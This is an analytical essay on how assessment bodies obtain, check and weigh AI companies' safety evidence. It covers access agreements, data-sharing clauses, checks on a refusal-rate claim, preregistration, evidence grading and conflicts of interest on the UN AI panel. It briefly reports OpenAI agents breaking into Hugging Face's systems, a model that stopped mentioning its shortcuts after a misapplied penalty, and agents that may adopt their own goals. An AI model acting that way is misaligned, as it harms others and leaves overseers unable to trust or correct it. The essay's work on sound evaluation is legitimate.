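In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to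 involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably deter anyone with bad news about the company.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope would be smaller than METR had proposed. (The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list.

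The critics are right that this falls short of the promise, but for a public assessment it is more useful to compare it with what outsiders had before. Reports under these terms should show which questions the assessors could not answer, which companies' own reports rarely do. The assessors set their own agendas, so an assessment body that wants a particular figure from inside OpenAI should send the question to an assessor while the assessor's staff are still on site.

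### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to get useful results from assessors' access. Knowing what access an assessor had tells readers only what it could look at. A finding is evidence for a claim if the assessor would probably have found something different had the claim been false, and that depends on how much time the assessor had, how the material was sampled and who chose it.

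Suppose a company gives an assessor access to 200,000 transcripts of its AI agents at work. The assessor has time to read 2,000 carefully and finds no sabotage. If the assessor picked those 2,000 at random, it can be 95% confident that sabotage occurs in no more than about 0.15% of the transcripts, which still allows for 300 cases. (If the true rate were 0.15%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.9985^2000, which is about 5%.) If the company picked the 2,000, the assessor can conclude nothing about the other 198,000. In either case, the assessor could truthfully report that it had access to everything.

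Time was a problem in one 2026 investigation. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that July, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days on site. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators described the agents' output as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

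Even good evidence may not change what companies or governments do. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center paper from November 2026, looked for companies' responses to outside evaluations. It collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings. It classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. For 154 (86%) of the 179 that met its criteria for significant risk, it found no public record of a specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211, and only one case involved binding action.

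The 86% probably overestimates how often companies ignored a finding. A response counted only if the company documented it in public and explicitly linked it to the finding, so a repair made without that public link counted as no response. But a writer who wants to report that a hazard exists in current models needs to know whether the company has fixed it, and for most of these findings the public record doesn't show this.

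### Meta's 2020 election studies

The best-documented attempt to let outsiders study a technology company from within took place at Meta (then called Facebook) around the 2020 US election. The company agreed to experiments on how Facebook and Instagram affected users' politics. Two academics, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led a group of 17 outside researchers who worked with Meta's staff.

The safeguards were better than most of those in the 2026 agreements. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plans before they saw the results. The lead academics had the final word on the text, and Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds. However, only Meta's staff could handle the raw data.

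The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who watched the collaboration and interviewed people on both sides. His assessment, "Independence by permission", appeared in *Science* in July 2023 alongside the first results. Wagner judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not think the project should be a model for future work with industry. Meta's staff knew what data the company had, while the academics could ask only for data they knew existed. The academics' independence depended on Meta's permission, which the company had no obligation to give again.

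In one experiment, some users saw posts in chronological order for three months from late September 2020, while others kept the normal feed, which an algorithm arranges. The change had no detectable effect on political polarisation. But around election day Meta introduced emergency measures, outside the study protocol, that made untrustworthy news less visible in the normal feed than usual for part of the experiment. In 2024 a group led by Chhandak Bagchi, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, argued in a letter to *Science* that these measures had cut users' exposure to misinformation by at least 24%.

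Meta replied that it had disclosed the emergency measures publicly at the time. Nobody has shown that it introduced them to influence the study, and it had good reasons for them during a tense election. The random assignment still supports a comparison between the two feeds as they were that autumn, but it is weaker evidence of how Facebook's algorithm affects people in an ordinary year, which is what most readers wanted to know. A dated list of product changes, attached to the data, would have helped someone reading the paper in 2023 far more than a public announcement made in 2020.

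Meta and its partners also disagreed about what the results meant. When the papers came out, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, presented them as further evidence that the platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that leading outside researchers thought this went too far. The academics' control over the papers did not extend to the press campaign.

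### The dataset with half the users missing

An academic intermediary can fail even when no one disputes its independence. In 2018 Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One to give researchers access to Facebook data. Charitable foundations paid for the research, and academics, not Facebook, chose the projects. Facebook took until February 2020 to release the main dataset, which showed how many people had viewed, clicked on and shared about 38 million web links.

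In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, of the University of Urbino, found that the dataset's numbers did not match those in a report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed content. Facebook then admitted that the dataset left out American users whose political leanings it could not detect, about half of its users in the country. It apologised and called the omission a technical error. By then, researchers had been working with the figures for well over a year.

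The error in Facebook's data can be explained without bad faith, which makes the case more worrying for anyone designing an intermediary. Social Science One had respected leaders and independent funding, but it received a file that Facebook had prepared, and it could not count the users behind the data. An outsider caught the error only because Facebook had published overlapping numbers elsewhere.

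### Analysis without copying the records

Facebook protected the users in that dataset with differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to published figures so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

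With ε = 0.5, no output is more than about 1.65 times as likely with your record as without it. For a simple count, which one person can change by at most 1, adding noise from a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked bell shape) with scale 1/ε is enough to guarantee this. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 2.8.

This noise would barely change a count of 300 banned accounts, but it would make a count of 3 useless. The protection also weakens with each answer. If a holder answers ten such questions about the same people, the guarantee for all ten together may be only ε = 5, which allows a ratio of about 148. An agreement that uses this method therefore has to set a total budget for ε and decide which questions get a share of it. Noise also can't fix missing data. Half of Facebook's American users would have been missing from the data at any value of ε.

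In secure remote analysis, the records stay on a locked-down system, researchers log in or send their code, and a reviewer checks the results before they leave. The University of Michigan's social science archive offers data from Meta's election studies this way, with some funding from Meta. Researchers can ask questions nobody foresaw, which a fixed table of noisy counts doesn't allow.

If the company runs the system, it can see every question before the researcher publishes the answer, and it decides which records to load. If a neutral body runs it, the company has to trust that body's security but can't watch the analysis. For most usage and misuse questions, a public assessment probably needs only a simple version, in which an independent analyst writes the query, watches the company run it on the full records, and takes away the totals.

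### Pooled safety data in aviation

Since 2007, dozens of American airlines have shared sensitive records, including flight-recorder data and reports from pilots and other staff, through a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, holds the data and removes identifying details. The Federal Aviation Administration pays for the programme but may not use the data to punish an airline. A board of government and industry representatives decides what the analysts study. Each airline can compare itself with the combined figures.

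This arrangement solves the problem faced by Alder and Birch, the two chatbot companies described earlier. No airline looks worse for contributing, because outsiders can't single it out. Aviation also has advantages that AI lacks. Aircraft record much the same measurements whoever operates them, there are enough airlines that combined figures don't reveal any one airline's data, and a crash frightens passengers away from all airlines.

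The public sees little of the pooled data, so even a successful pool of AI incident data would not automatically supply a public assessment. A pool doesn't guarantee action either. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found that the FAA already had records of 15,214 occasions in just over three years when aircraft had come close to helicopters near the same airport. A neutral holder needs a duty to report such patterns.

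### The clauses an agreement needs

The periods in this table are suggestions and should fit the assessment's timetable. The confidentiality terms in the section on legal obstacles apply in addition to these clauses.

| Clause | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The company lists every test or dataset it has on the question, including those it does not supply | It sends seven passes and leaves out three failures |
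| The holder may request more, and publishes each refusal | The company steers the holder towards its best material |
| The company states which users, products and periods the data omit, and reconciles the totals with its published figures | Half the users are missing and nobody notices |
| The company supplies a dated list of changes to the product, its rules and its detection systems | An emergency measure alters the results during the study |
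| The holder draws its own samples and has enough time to examine them | The report describes wide access but rests on a selection by the company |
| Any employee may speak to the holder in private, and the company may not retaliate | People with bad news are not on the approved list |
| Redactions need a reason from a closed list, and the report marks each one | "Non-public information" covers most of the important evidence |
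| The company has 21 days to comment, after which the holder may publish. Only an unfixed security flaw justifies a longer delay, of 90 days at most | A bad result misses the assessment's cut-off date |
| The holder takes no fee or equity from the company, and discloses any free computing | The holder softens a finding to protect its income |
| The company may not withdraw data it has supplied because of what they show | Independence lasts only as long as the company's permission |
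| Named assessment bodies may receive the findings, including those on unreleased models in general terms | A government institute or assessor knows the answer but cannot pass it on |
| Both sides report errors they discover later, and the holder republishes the figures | Researchers use a faulty dataset for more than a year |
| The company answers each serious finding in public within 60 days | Outsiders cannot tell whether it fixed the problem |
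| Anyone may read the agreement | Readers mistake a narrow pilot for full access |

Redaction is likely to take the most negotiation. A workable clause might read:

> The company may remove a passage only if it identifies a customer or user, contains legally privileged advice, describes an unfixed security flaw, or would give a competitor specific technical instructions. It may not remove a passage because the finding is unfavourable. The holder will mark each removal and state the reason for it and whether the holder's conclusion depends on the missing text. If the company and the holder disagree, a person both named in advance will read the passage and decide within ten days.

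A company that is free to refuse will not agree to all 14 clauses. The list of existing tests, the marked redactions and the fixed publication date deserve the hardest bargaining, because they let readers see what is missing even if the company concedes nothing else. The holder can concede more on the breadth of access. Six weeks of work on one well-defined question, with a firm right to publish, will probably help a public assessment more than a year of open access to the company's office if the company must approve every sentence.

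## Checking a submission and deciding its weight

A good agreement gives an assessment body a company's data and the right to ask questions about them. The body must then check whether the figures are correct and complete, and decide how much of its report can depend on them.

Alder, the invented chatbot company from the section on competitive obstacles, submits one figure: its new model refused 98% of 5,000 dangerous requests. The first three checks below need only documents, so they come before the ones that need access to records or outside help.

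### Six checks, in order

The body first asks Alder for a list of every test it ran on this question, including abandoned runs and tests of earlier versions. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much a researcher can hide without such a list. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings. Some combinations showed strong anchoring, some showed none and some showed the reverse, so a researcher could have reported any of the three. An extra run costs pennies, and readers can't detect it from the write-up.

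Alder should be able to produce the list easily. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, tells evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded, and to tag each log as a debugging, development or final run. A list that contains only the submitted test is a bad sign, because hardly any team gets a test working at the first attempt. Gaps in the run numbers are also a bad sign.

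Next, the body compares the submission with any plan that Alder registered. The submission fails if its main measure or pass mark differs from the plan's, if it omits a planned test without explanation, or if the plan is dated after the first run. Most companies will have no registered plan. The body can then ask for dated internal planning documents, which are weaker evidence because the company chooses which ones to hand over.

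The third check is on denominators. Alder's records should show 5,000 attempts and 4,900 refusals, to match its reported 98%. Arithmetic sometimes exposes a problem without any records. With 40 attempts, every pass rate is a multiple of 2.5%, so a company that reports 84% on 40 attempts has dropped some of them or used a different total.

For the fourth check, the body recomputes a sample from the raw records. A language model probably graded Alder's 5,000 answers, and the International Network advises evaluators to compare such graders with human judgement on a representative sample. The body has people read 200 of the 4,900 "refusals", chosen at random. In ten of them (5%), the tested model declined in its first sentence and then helped anyway. This suggests that about 245 of the 4,900 were not refusals. The refusal rate falls to about 93%, or between 89% and 95% allowing for chance in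 the sample, and the share of dangerous requests that got through rises from 2% to about 7%.

The body should also reread the 100 answers marked as failures, since mistakes there would have counted against Alder. The submission fails this check if the corrected figure no longer supports the claim, or if Alder can't find the records.

Fifth, the body compares the result with other companies' figures and outside evidence, but there is often nothing to compare it with. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold.

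Disagreement is therefore common and is weak evidence of dishonesty. The threshold does not account for chance variation, and an outsider may get a lower score because a hosting company runs a degraded copy of the model. A favourable outlier is worrying when no difference in set-up explains it. Nobody outside the company can reproduce usage and misuse figures, but the body can check them against police reports, security firms' findings or user surveys.

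Finally, the body asks what result would have stopped Alder from sharing. The best answer is a written commitment, made before the test, to share any result. An unfavourable result that Alder has already shared is also reassuring. "We would have looked into it and rerun the test" is a failing answer, though staff may give it in good faith, because Alder would have treated a bad score as a mistake but accepted a good one as a finding. The body asks this question last so that it can compare the answer with the list of tests.

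### What the withheld part can hide

Even perfect checks on the shared records reveal nothing directly about the records a company kept back. But the body can calculate how far those could change the answer. Suppose a company shares 80% of its traffic, measured in conversations, and incidents occur in 1% of it. Call the incident rate in the withheld 20% *w*. The overall rate is the average of the two parts, weighted by size:

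overall rate = 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × *w* = 0.8% + 0.2*w*

Outsiders don't know *w*, but it must lie between 0% and 100%. If it is 0%, the overall rate is 0.8%. If it is 100%, the overall rate is 0.8% + 20% = 20.8%. The economist Charles Manski developed worst-case bounds of this kind for problems such as surveys that some people don't answer. The gap between the bounds always equals the withheld share, here 20 percentage points, so studying the shared data more carefully doesn't narrow it.

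The upper bound is extreme, so it helps to calculate how high the incident rate in the withheld part would have to be to make a sentence in the report false. If the draft says that incidents occur in fewer than 5% of conversations, *w* would have to reach (5% − 0.8%) / 0.2 = 21%. A rate 21 times that of the shared part seems unlikely if the company left out conversations more or less at random, but much less so if it left out a product with many incidents.

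Now suppose that an independent reviewer draws a random sample of the withheld conversations and finds incidents in 3% of them. The estimate becomes

0.8% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.4%

If the sample had 1,000 conversations and 30 incidents, sampling error alone would leave *w* between about 2.1% and 4.3%, and the overall rate between about 1.2% and 1.7%. The sample would therefore narrow the range for the overall rate from 20 percentage points to half a point. An assessment body that has to choose should negotiate for a small random sample of the missing conversations before a larger share of the traffic.

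The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The company has measured the 80% correctly. If it is a share of users or revenue, the weights are wrong.
- Both parts cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident.
- The company detects every incident in the shared part. If it misses half, the rate there is really 2% and the bounds move to 1.6% and 21.6%.
- The reviewer also detects every incident in the sample, and draws it from all the withheld traffic. If the company picks the 1,000 conversations, the range goes back to nearly its full width.

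### Registering AI evaluations in advance

The second check would be far more useful if companies registered their evaluations, as drug companies register trials. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, give the most detailed proposal for how this would work:

1. The evaluator settles the purpose of the evaluation, the methods, and how it will analyse the data.
2. Before collecting any data, it files this plan in a repository that stamps it with the date. The plan can be public, or open only to a trusted third party or review board, which may ask for changes.
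3. The evaluator runs the test and analyses the results. It may depart from the plan.
4. It files a final report next to the plan and explains each departure.

If a registry keeps plans private, a company could file ten that predict different results and later reveal only the one whose prediction came true. The registry should therefore publish how many plans each company has filed, and when, even if it keeps their contents secret.

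Others have made similar proposals. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* discusses a version of pre-registration for machine learning in which researchers answer a set of questions before they train a model. *Reproducibility* (2025) calls for mandatory registration and notes that AI research venues don't require it. Vaccaro wants conferences, journals and funders to make pre-registration standard, with a form on which researchers report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. The International Network calls pre-registration best practice.

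Britain has gone furthest in planning evaluations in advance. According to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, staff write, review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start work on the model. The plan covers the method, the scoring and the kind of headline statements to expect. But it serves mostly as quality control inside the institute, and outsiders can't use it because they don't see it.

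Public registration seems almost non-existent. The field for a link to a registered plan was empty for all 635 benchmarks in Reuel and colleagues' database. Some plans may be missing from the database, since it draws mainly on published scores and benchmark documents.

#### Why fast model changes make registration hard

An AI developer may replace the version named in the plan before the test begins, whereas a drug stays the same molecule throughout a trial. Vaccaro warns that a provider can change a model's behaviour while keeping its name. A plan therefore has to identify the exact version and state what happens if the company replaces it.

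Evaluators also need to adapt prompts to each new model, because a prompt that suits one may make another look incompetent. This is why the British institute leaves final prompts and settings out of its plans. But that freedom also creates much of the opportunity for selection. The International Network's guidance includes a partial remedy, which is to split the test questions. Evaluators tune their prompts on one set, typically 70–80% of the questions, and report results only from the rest, which they must not look at while tuning. A plan can specify this split in advance.

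Developers often test a model in the last weeks before release, and Carro and colleagues accept that their protocol is poorly suited to very short timelines. The British institute responds to the same pressure by registering early, because there is no time to design a good test once the model arrives. Both can be right, since a team can prepare a repeat of last year's test in advance but not a test for a danger it has only just noticed.

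The hardest problem is that the company can run the test first and register it afterwards. A medical researcher can't observe patients who haven't joined the trial, but a developer already has the model on its own servers. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, use the rapid release of new models as a safeguard. A researcher registers the whole procedure, then runs it on the first suitable model released afterwards. Nobody can have tuned the procedure to that model, because the model didn't exist when the procedure was registered.

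Researchers used two tasks with known answers to test whether set-ups that produced false findings on one model would also do so on the next. In one task, models had to spot AI-written reviews among scientific reviews from 2020, when there should have been none. In the other, models compared people's food diaries for two consecutive days, and the second day should have been lower in calories about half the time. Across 20 models and 11 set-ups, a set-up that produced a false finding on one model did not do so on the next in about 73% of cases. The team then registered its own experiment. Of the seven set-ups that had produced false findings on the previous model, six did not produce them on the first eligible model released afterwards.

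The threshold for a false finding was low. In the food task, 53 answers out of 100 were enough, and a fair coin would reach that about 31% of the time. Some of the protection may therefore come from lucky results failing to repeat, which rerunning the same model on new data would also reveal. Even with this protection, more than a quarter of the false findings survived.

The method is for researchers who use other people's models as instruments. An assessment body would have to change it to apply it to developers, because a developer has its next model long before the public does and could train it to pass. Alder could register its refusal test before it starts training the next model, and an outsider could hold the 5,000 requests until the test. That would work for tests that stay useful from one model to the next, but it wouldn't help with new risks.

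### What reporting standards ask for

If there is no registered plan, a detailed report is the next best evidence. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria for how companies report benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Among other things, a report should give the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the score. It should also say which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether the company set those thresholds before or after the test. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

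A company can omit hazardous details without losing points if it shows them to an independent body, such as an AI security institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. An assessment body could use the same arrangement for trade secrets. The score measures only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the company describes it honestly.

The International Network's guidance gives more detail on how to run a test. It recommends that evaluators keep full logs of the model's answers and the grader's decisions, which are needed for the fourth check. But it doesn't cover tests of safeguards, of AI agents or of how models tend to behave. Alder's refusal test falls outside both this guidance and McCaslin and colleagues' standard, as would many of the figures companies use to show that a product is safe.

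Other standards are unfinished or have a different scope. The US standards agency, NIST, has drafted guidelines on choosing, running and reporting benchmark tests, and the International Network builds on them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments with human participants, lists selective reporting and undisclosed conflicts of interest among the threats to a trial.

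Reuel and colleagues checked published results for a few basic settings that an outsider would need to repeat a test, and 96.5% of the results lacked at least one. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported a score, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the settings on average and the developers supplied none. An assessment body should therefore expect to have to ask for these settings.

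### Three rules for admitting company data

An assessment body needs a rule for figures that outsiders can't check, and it should choose the rule before it sees the figures. It could exclude them, admit them with a label, or admit them only after independent verification. The traffic example shows what readers would get in each case:

| Rule | What the report could print |
|---|---|
| Exclude | No reliable public figure exists for how often incidents occur. |
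| Label | The company reports incidents in 1% of the 80% of traffic it shared. The overall rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%. |
| Verify first | Incidents occur in about 1.4% of traffic, according to company records and an independent sample. |

The best argument for exclusion is that it treats every company alike and requires no judgement about whom to trust. It also gives companies a reason to open their records, because they have to let people check their good results to get them into the report. Exclusion also stops the 1% figure from gaining the authority of an international panel when a minister quotes it without the label. The cancer agency IARC took roughly this approach to glyphosate, relying mostly on public research. However, company data are sometimes the only data available, and if the report excludes them, policymakers may rely on the same figures from a press release,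 with no warning attached.

Labelling claims that rest on company data suits a report whose writers have three months and no power to inspect anything. It lets them keep useful evidence that no outsider could have produced, such as Google's October 2026 account of how a misapplied penalty led a model to stop mentioning many of its shortcuts. Readers can also apply their own standards, and those who trust no company can skip the labelled claims. The rule works only if the label is specific, because readers would soon stop noticing "Source: company data" if it appeared under half the charts in a chapter.

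Verification gives the most reliable evidence, and the FDA's reviews of antidepressants show what it can achieve. A verified figure can support a decision in a way that a labelled one can't. However, verifiers are scarce and slow, and they need the company's cooperation, so relying on verification favours companies with the resources to host them. Verification can also create false confidence if the verifier never asks how many tests the company ran.

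How the body treats a claim should depend on what readers will do with it. If a reassuring claim might lead a government to relax, such as that a model can't help with a cyberattack or that incidents are rare, the body should verify it before including it. A label is enough for background facts and for most findings that count against the company. Some alarming findings also help the company by making its product look powerful, and the body should note this on the label. It should exclude a figure if the company refuses to provide the list of tests or the denominator, because nobody can interpret the figure without them.

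### How medicine grades evidence

Admission is a yes-or-no decision, but admitted evidence can be strong or weak. Medicine has a common way to express the difference, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers take all the evidence on one outcome, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and rate their confidence in it as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons:

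- Risk of bias: the studies have flaws, such as patients who dropped out.
- Inconsistency: the studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness: the studies looked at different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones that matter.
- Imprecision: the studies are too small to pin down the effect.
- Publication bias: unfavourable studies are probably missing.

Reviewers can raise the rating, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden it. Two reviewers can still disagree, but only about a particular step, which other people can examine.

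AI policy has no established equivalent. Its methods for deciding whether evidence is credible, and for combining studies that conflict, are at an early stage, and it can't rely on peer review instead. The first *International AI Safety Report* relied on its writers' own judgement of a source's originality, its influence, and how open it was about its methods and limitations. These criteria are sensible, but readers can't tell from the report how well any particular source met them.

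GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating apply fairly well to AI. The list of tests is relevant to publication bias, the regraded sample to risk of bias, and the outside comparison to inconsistency. Indirectness will lower the rating of AI evidence more than it usually lowers that of medical evidence, because tests differ from real use and models go out of date. GRADE's starting levels apply less well, since a benchmark score is neither a randomised trial nor an observational study of patients.

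### A rating and a label for one company claim

McCaslin and colleagues cite a trial from Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude 4 as an example of a valuable test whose worth depends on whether outsiders can scrutinise the method. Groups of about eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another could also use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards. An outside firm graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25% on average and the Claude group 63%, each with a margin of ±13 points.

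The claim being rated is that Claude Opus 4 helped people write better plans than the internet alone did. If participants were randomly assigned to use Claude, the evidence starts with a rating of high.

It loses one level for imprecision, though how imprecise it is depends on what ±13 means. If ±13 is the standard deviation across participants and each group had nine people, the 95% range for the 38-point difference is about 26 to 50 points. If it is the standard error of each average, the range is about 2 to 74. McCaslin and colleagues ask for uncertainty measures in their standard because the same two averages can support very different conclusions.

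The evidence loses another level for risk of bias, because participants knew whether they had Claude, which may have affected how hard they tried, and outsiders can't regrade the plans. It doesn't lose a level for publication bias, because the result supported Anthropic's decision to release the model with stricter and more expensive safeguards. It doesn't gain a level for this either, because the result also helped advertise the model as capable. The final rating is low.

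The same trial gets very low as evidence that Claude would help someone build a weapon. Writing a plan is an indirect measure of that, because laboratory work can defeat people who have a good plan. A report could print this label beside the claim:

Anthropic designed and paid for the trial, and a firm working for Anthropic graded the plans. Anthropic registered no public plan for the trial in advance. Readers can see the average scores but not the graded plans, and no outsider has published a repeat of the trial. A high score meant more expensive safeguards for Anthropic, but it also made the model look capable. Confidence in the findings is low for help with planning and very low for help with building a weapon.

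If Anthropic let an independent team regrade a random sample of the plans and the team confirmed the original scores, the third line would change and the rating for planning might rise to moderate. The rating for building a weapon would stay the same until somebody ran a different trial.

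## Managing the interests of authors, reviewers and funders

In the example above, Alder's corrected refusal rate was about 93%. One author might write that the model refuses the great majority of dangerous requests, and another that about one dangerous request in 14 gets through. Both sentences are accurate, but a minister who reads the first will probably worry less. If its author owns shares in Alder, nobody can tell by rechecking Alder's records whether the shares affected the wording.

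Authors make many judgement calls, such as which studies to cite, how far to lower a rating for a small sample and which risks get a chapter. Reviewers influence these choices through their comments, and funders can influence them by deciding what to pay for. So an assessment body has to manage the interests of all three groups even when there is nothing wrong with the data.

### Which ties matter

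| Tie | How it could affect judgement | What to ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Employment or consulting | The company pays the author, who may also know of a bad result and have a duty to keep it secret | Employer, role, confidentiality duties |
| Shares and options | Their value may depend on what the assessment concludes | Company, approximate value, family holdings |
| Grants | The author may want the funder to renew them | Funder, amount, any right to review results |
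| Computing credits and free model access | The author's research may stop if the company withdraws them | Value, end date, who can cancel them |
| Past or expected jobs | Former staff may keep shares, and future staff may want to please | Dates, unvested shares, current job talks |
| Rival ventures | The author gains if a competitor looks bad | Role, funding, what the venture offers |

Computing credits are easy to miss because the author receives no money, but a university lab may depend on them more than on a small grant. An expected job is even easier to miss because there may be no document to disclose. Members can at least promise to report job talks with AI companies as soon as they begin.

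A public position on AI risk needs different treatment. Scientists who have warned for years that people may lose control of AI gain some standing if an assessment agrees with them, as do scientists who have called such warnings exaggerated. But a body that excluded everyone with a known view would lose most of the people who have thought hard about the question. It does better to assign people who disagree to the same chapter and publish the disagreements they can't settle. It still can't ignore the problem, because the *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report however competent its authors are.

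### The UN panel's rule, members and donors

The UN General Assembly requires members of its AI panel to disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal ones, when nominated and throughout their term. No more than two members may share an affiliation.

A June draft of the resolution (UN, 2025) only encouraged disclosure, but it covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. A later UN draft made disclosure compulsory but dropped those three adjectives, and the final text kept both changes. A member can therefore argue that the rule doesn't cover a conflict that is only perceived. The resolution also leaves open who reads the declarations, whether the public may see them and when a member must stand aside.

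The *Panel Members* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives affiliations in short biographies. Joëlle Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft lab in Kenya and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. Other members have posts at Sberbank, a Russian bank, and Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI. The biographies don't show who owns shares or receives computing credits.

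António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told a press conference that members of the UN's AI panel would be "independent of any government, company, or institution". Members also promise not to take instructions from anyone, but a member employed by a company can keep that promise and still be paid by the company. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke writes that governments widely agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies. He doubts that this is achievable when four of the 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States.

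These interests became harder to overlook in September 2026, when the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. In its announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel blamed neglect of basic cybersecurity and warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Google DeepMind and Meta compete with OpenAI, while Microsoft is a major investor in it. LawZero could attract support if governments lose faith in current training methods. These interests could favor different conclusions, and none of them makes the brief wrong, but readers would need to know who drafted it and who recused themselves.

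Members' public positions differ too. On the day the panel released the brief, Barral said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Bengio, long known for his warnings, called for a rational global discussion of the uncertainty and severity of the risks.

The panel also depends on donors, because the General Assembly gave it no new money. The United Nations lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on technology wealth. No AI company is on the list, but the resolution invites private companies to contribute, so a company that supplies data to the panel could also become a donor. The resolution requires the UN to make contributions public, and the UN has published the donors' names but not the amounts.

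### The July 2026 criticism and what followed

On 8 July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that readers had to take the panel's independence on trust. They could not find declarations by individual members, figures for donations, any conditions set by donors, or a split between money and help in kind. They stressed that these gaps are not evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

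Their other main objection is that the panel's claims about capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, even though the panel itself warns that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Tucker and colleagues wanted the panel to explain how it corrects for this. For example, according to flyingpenguin's blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, the panel's account of Claude Mythos's hacking abilities cites two Anthropic pages and a post by a Mozilla employee whose organisation took part in Anthropic's programme for the model.

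The criticism is fair, but it doesn't mean the panel should have left the evidence out. The panel could have addressed much of the criticism with little effort by adding labels like the one suggested above for Anthropic's trial.

Tucker and colleagues also noticed that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some prominent members. They object that the panel never explained how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers can't tell whether the emphasis came from the evidence or from the panel's membership. They don't question those members' integrity.

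The critics proposed a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules for recusing members from decisions in which they have a conflict. They also called for pooled funding, so that no donor's money pays for a particular output, and for a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy agenda. The three staff who help with drafting already answer to the panel on content. The critics have ties as well, which their article discloses. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network.

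On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" after an investigation into the panel's ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. In November, Kahl (2026) wrote in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the UN had assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on recusal where necessary. If so, the panel has more safeguards than its critics could see. But the UN does not appear to have published the declarations, the recusals or a general rule, so outsiders still can't check whether members recused themselves when they should have.

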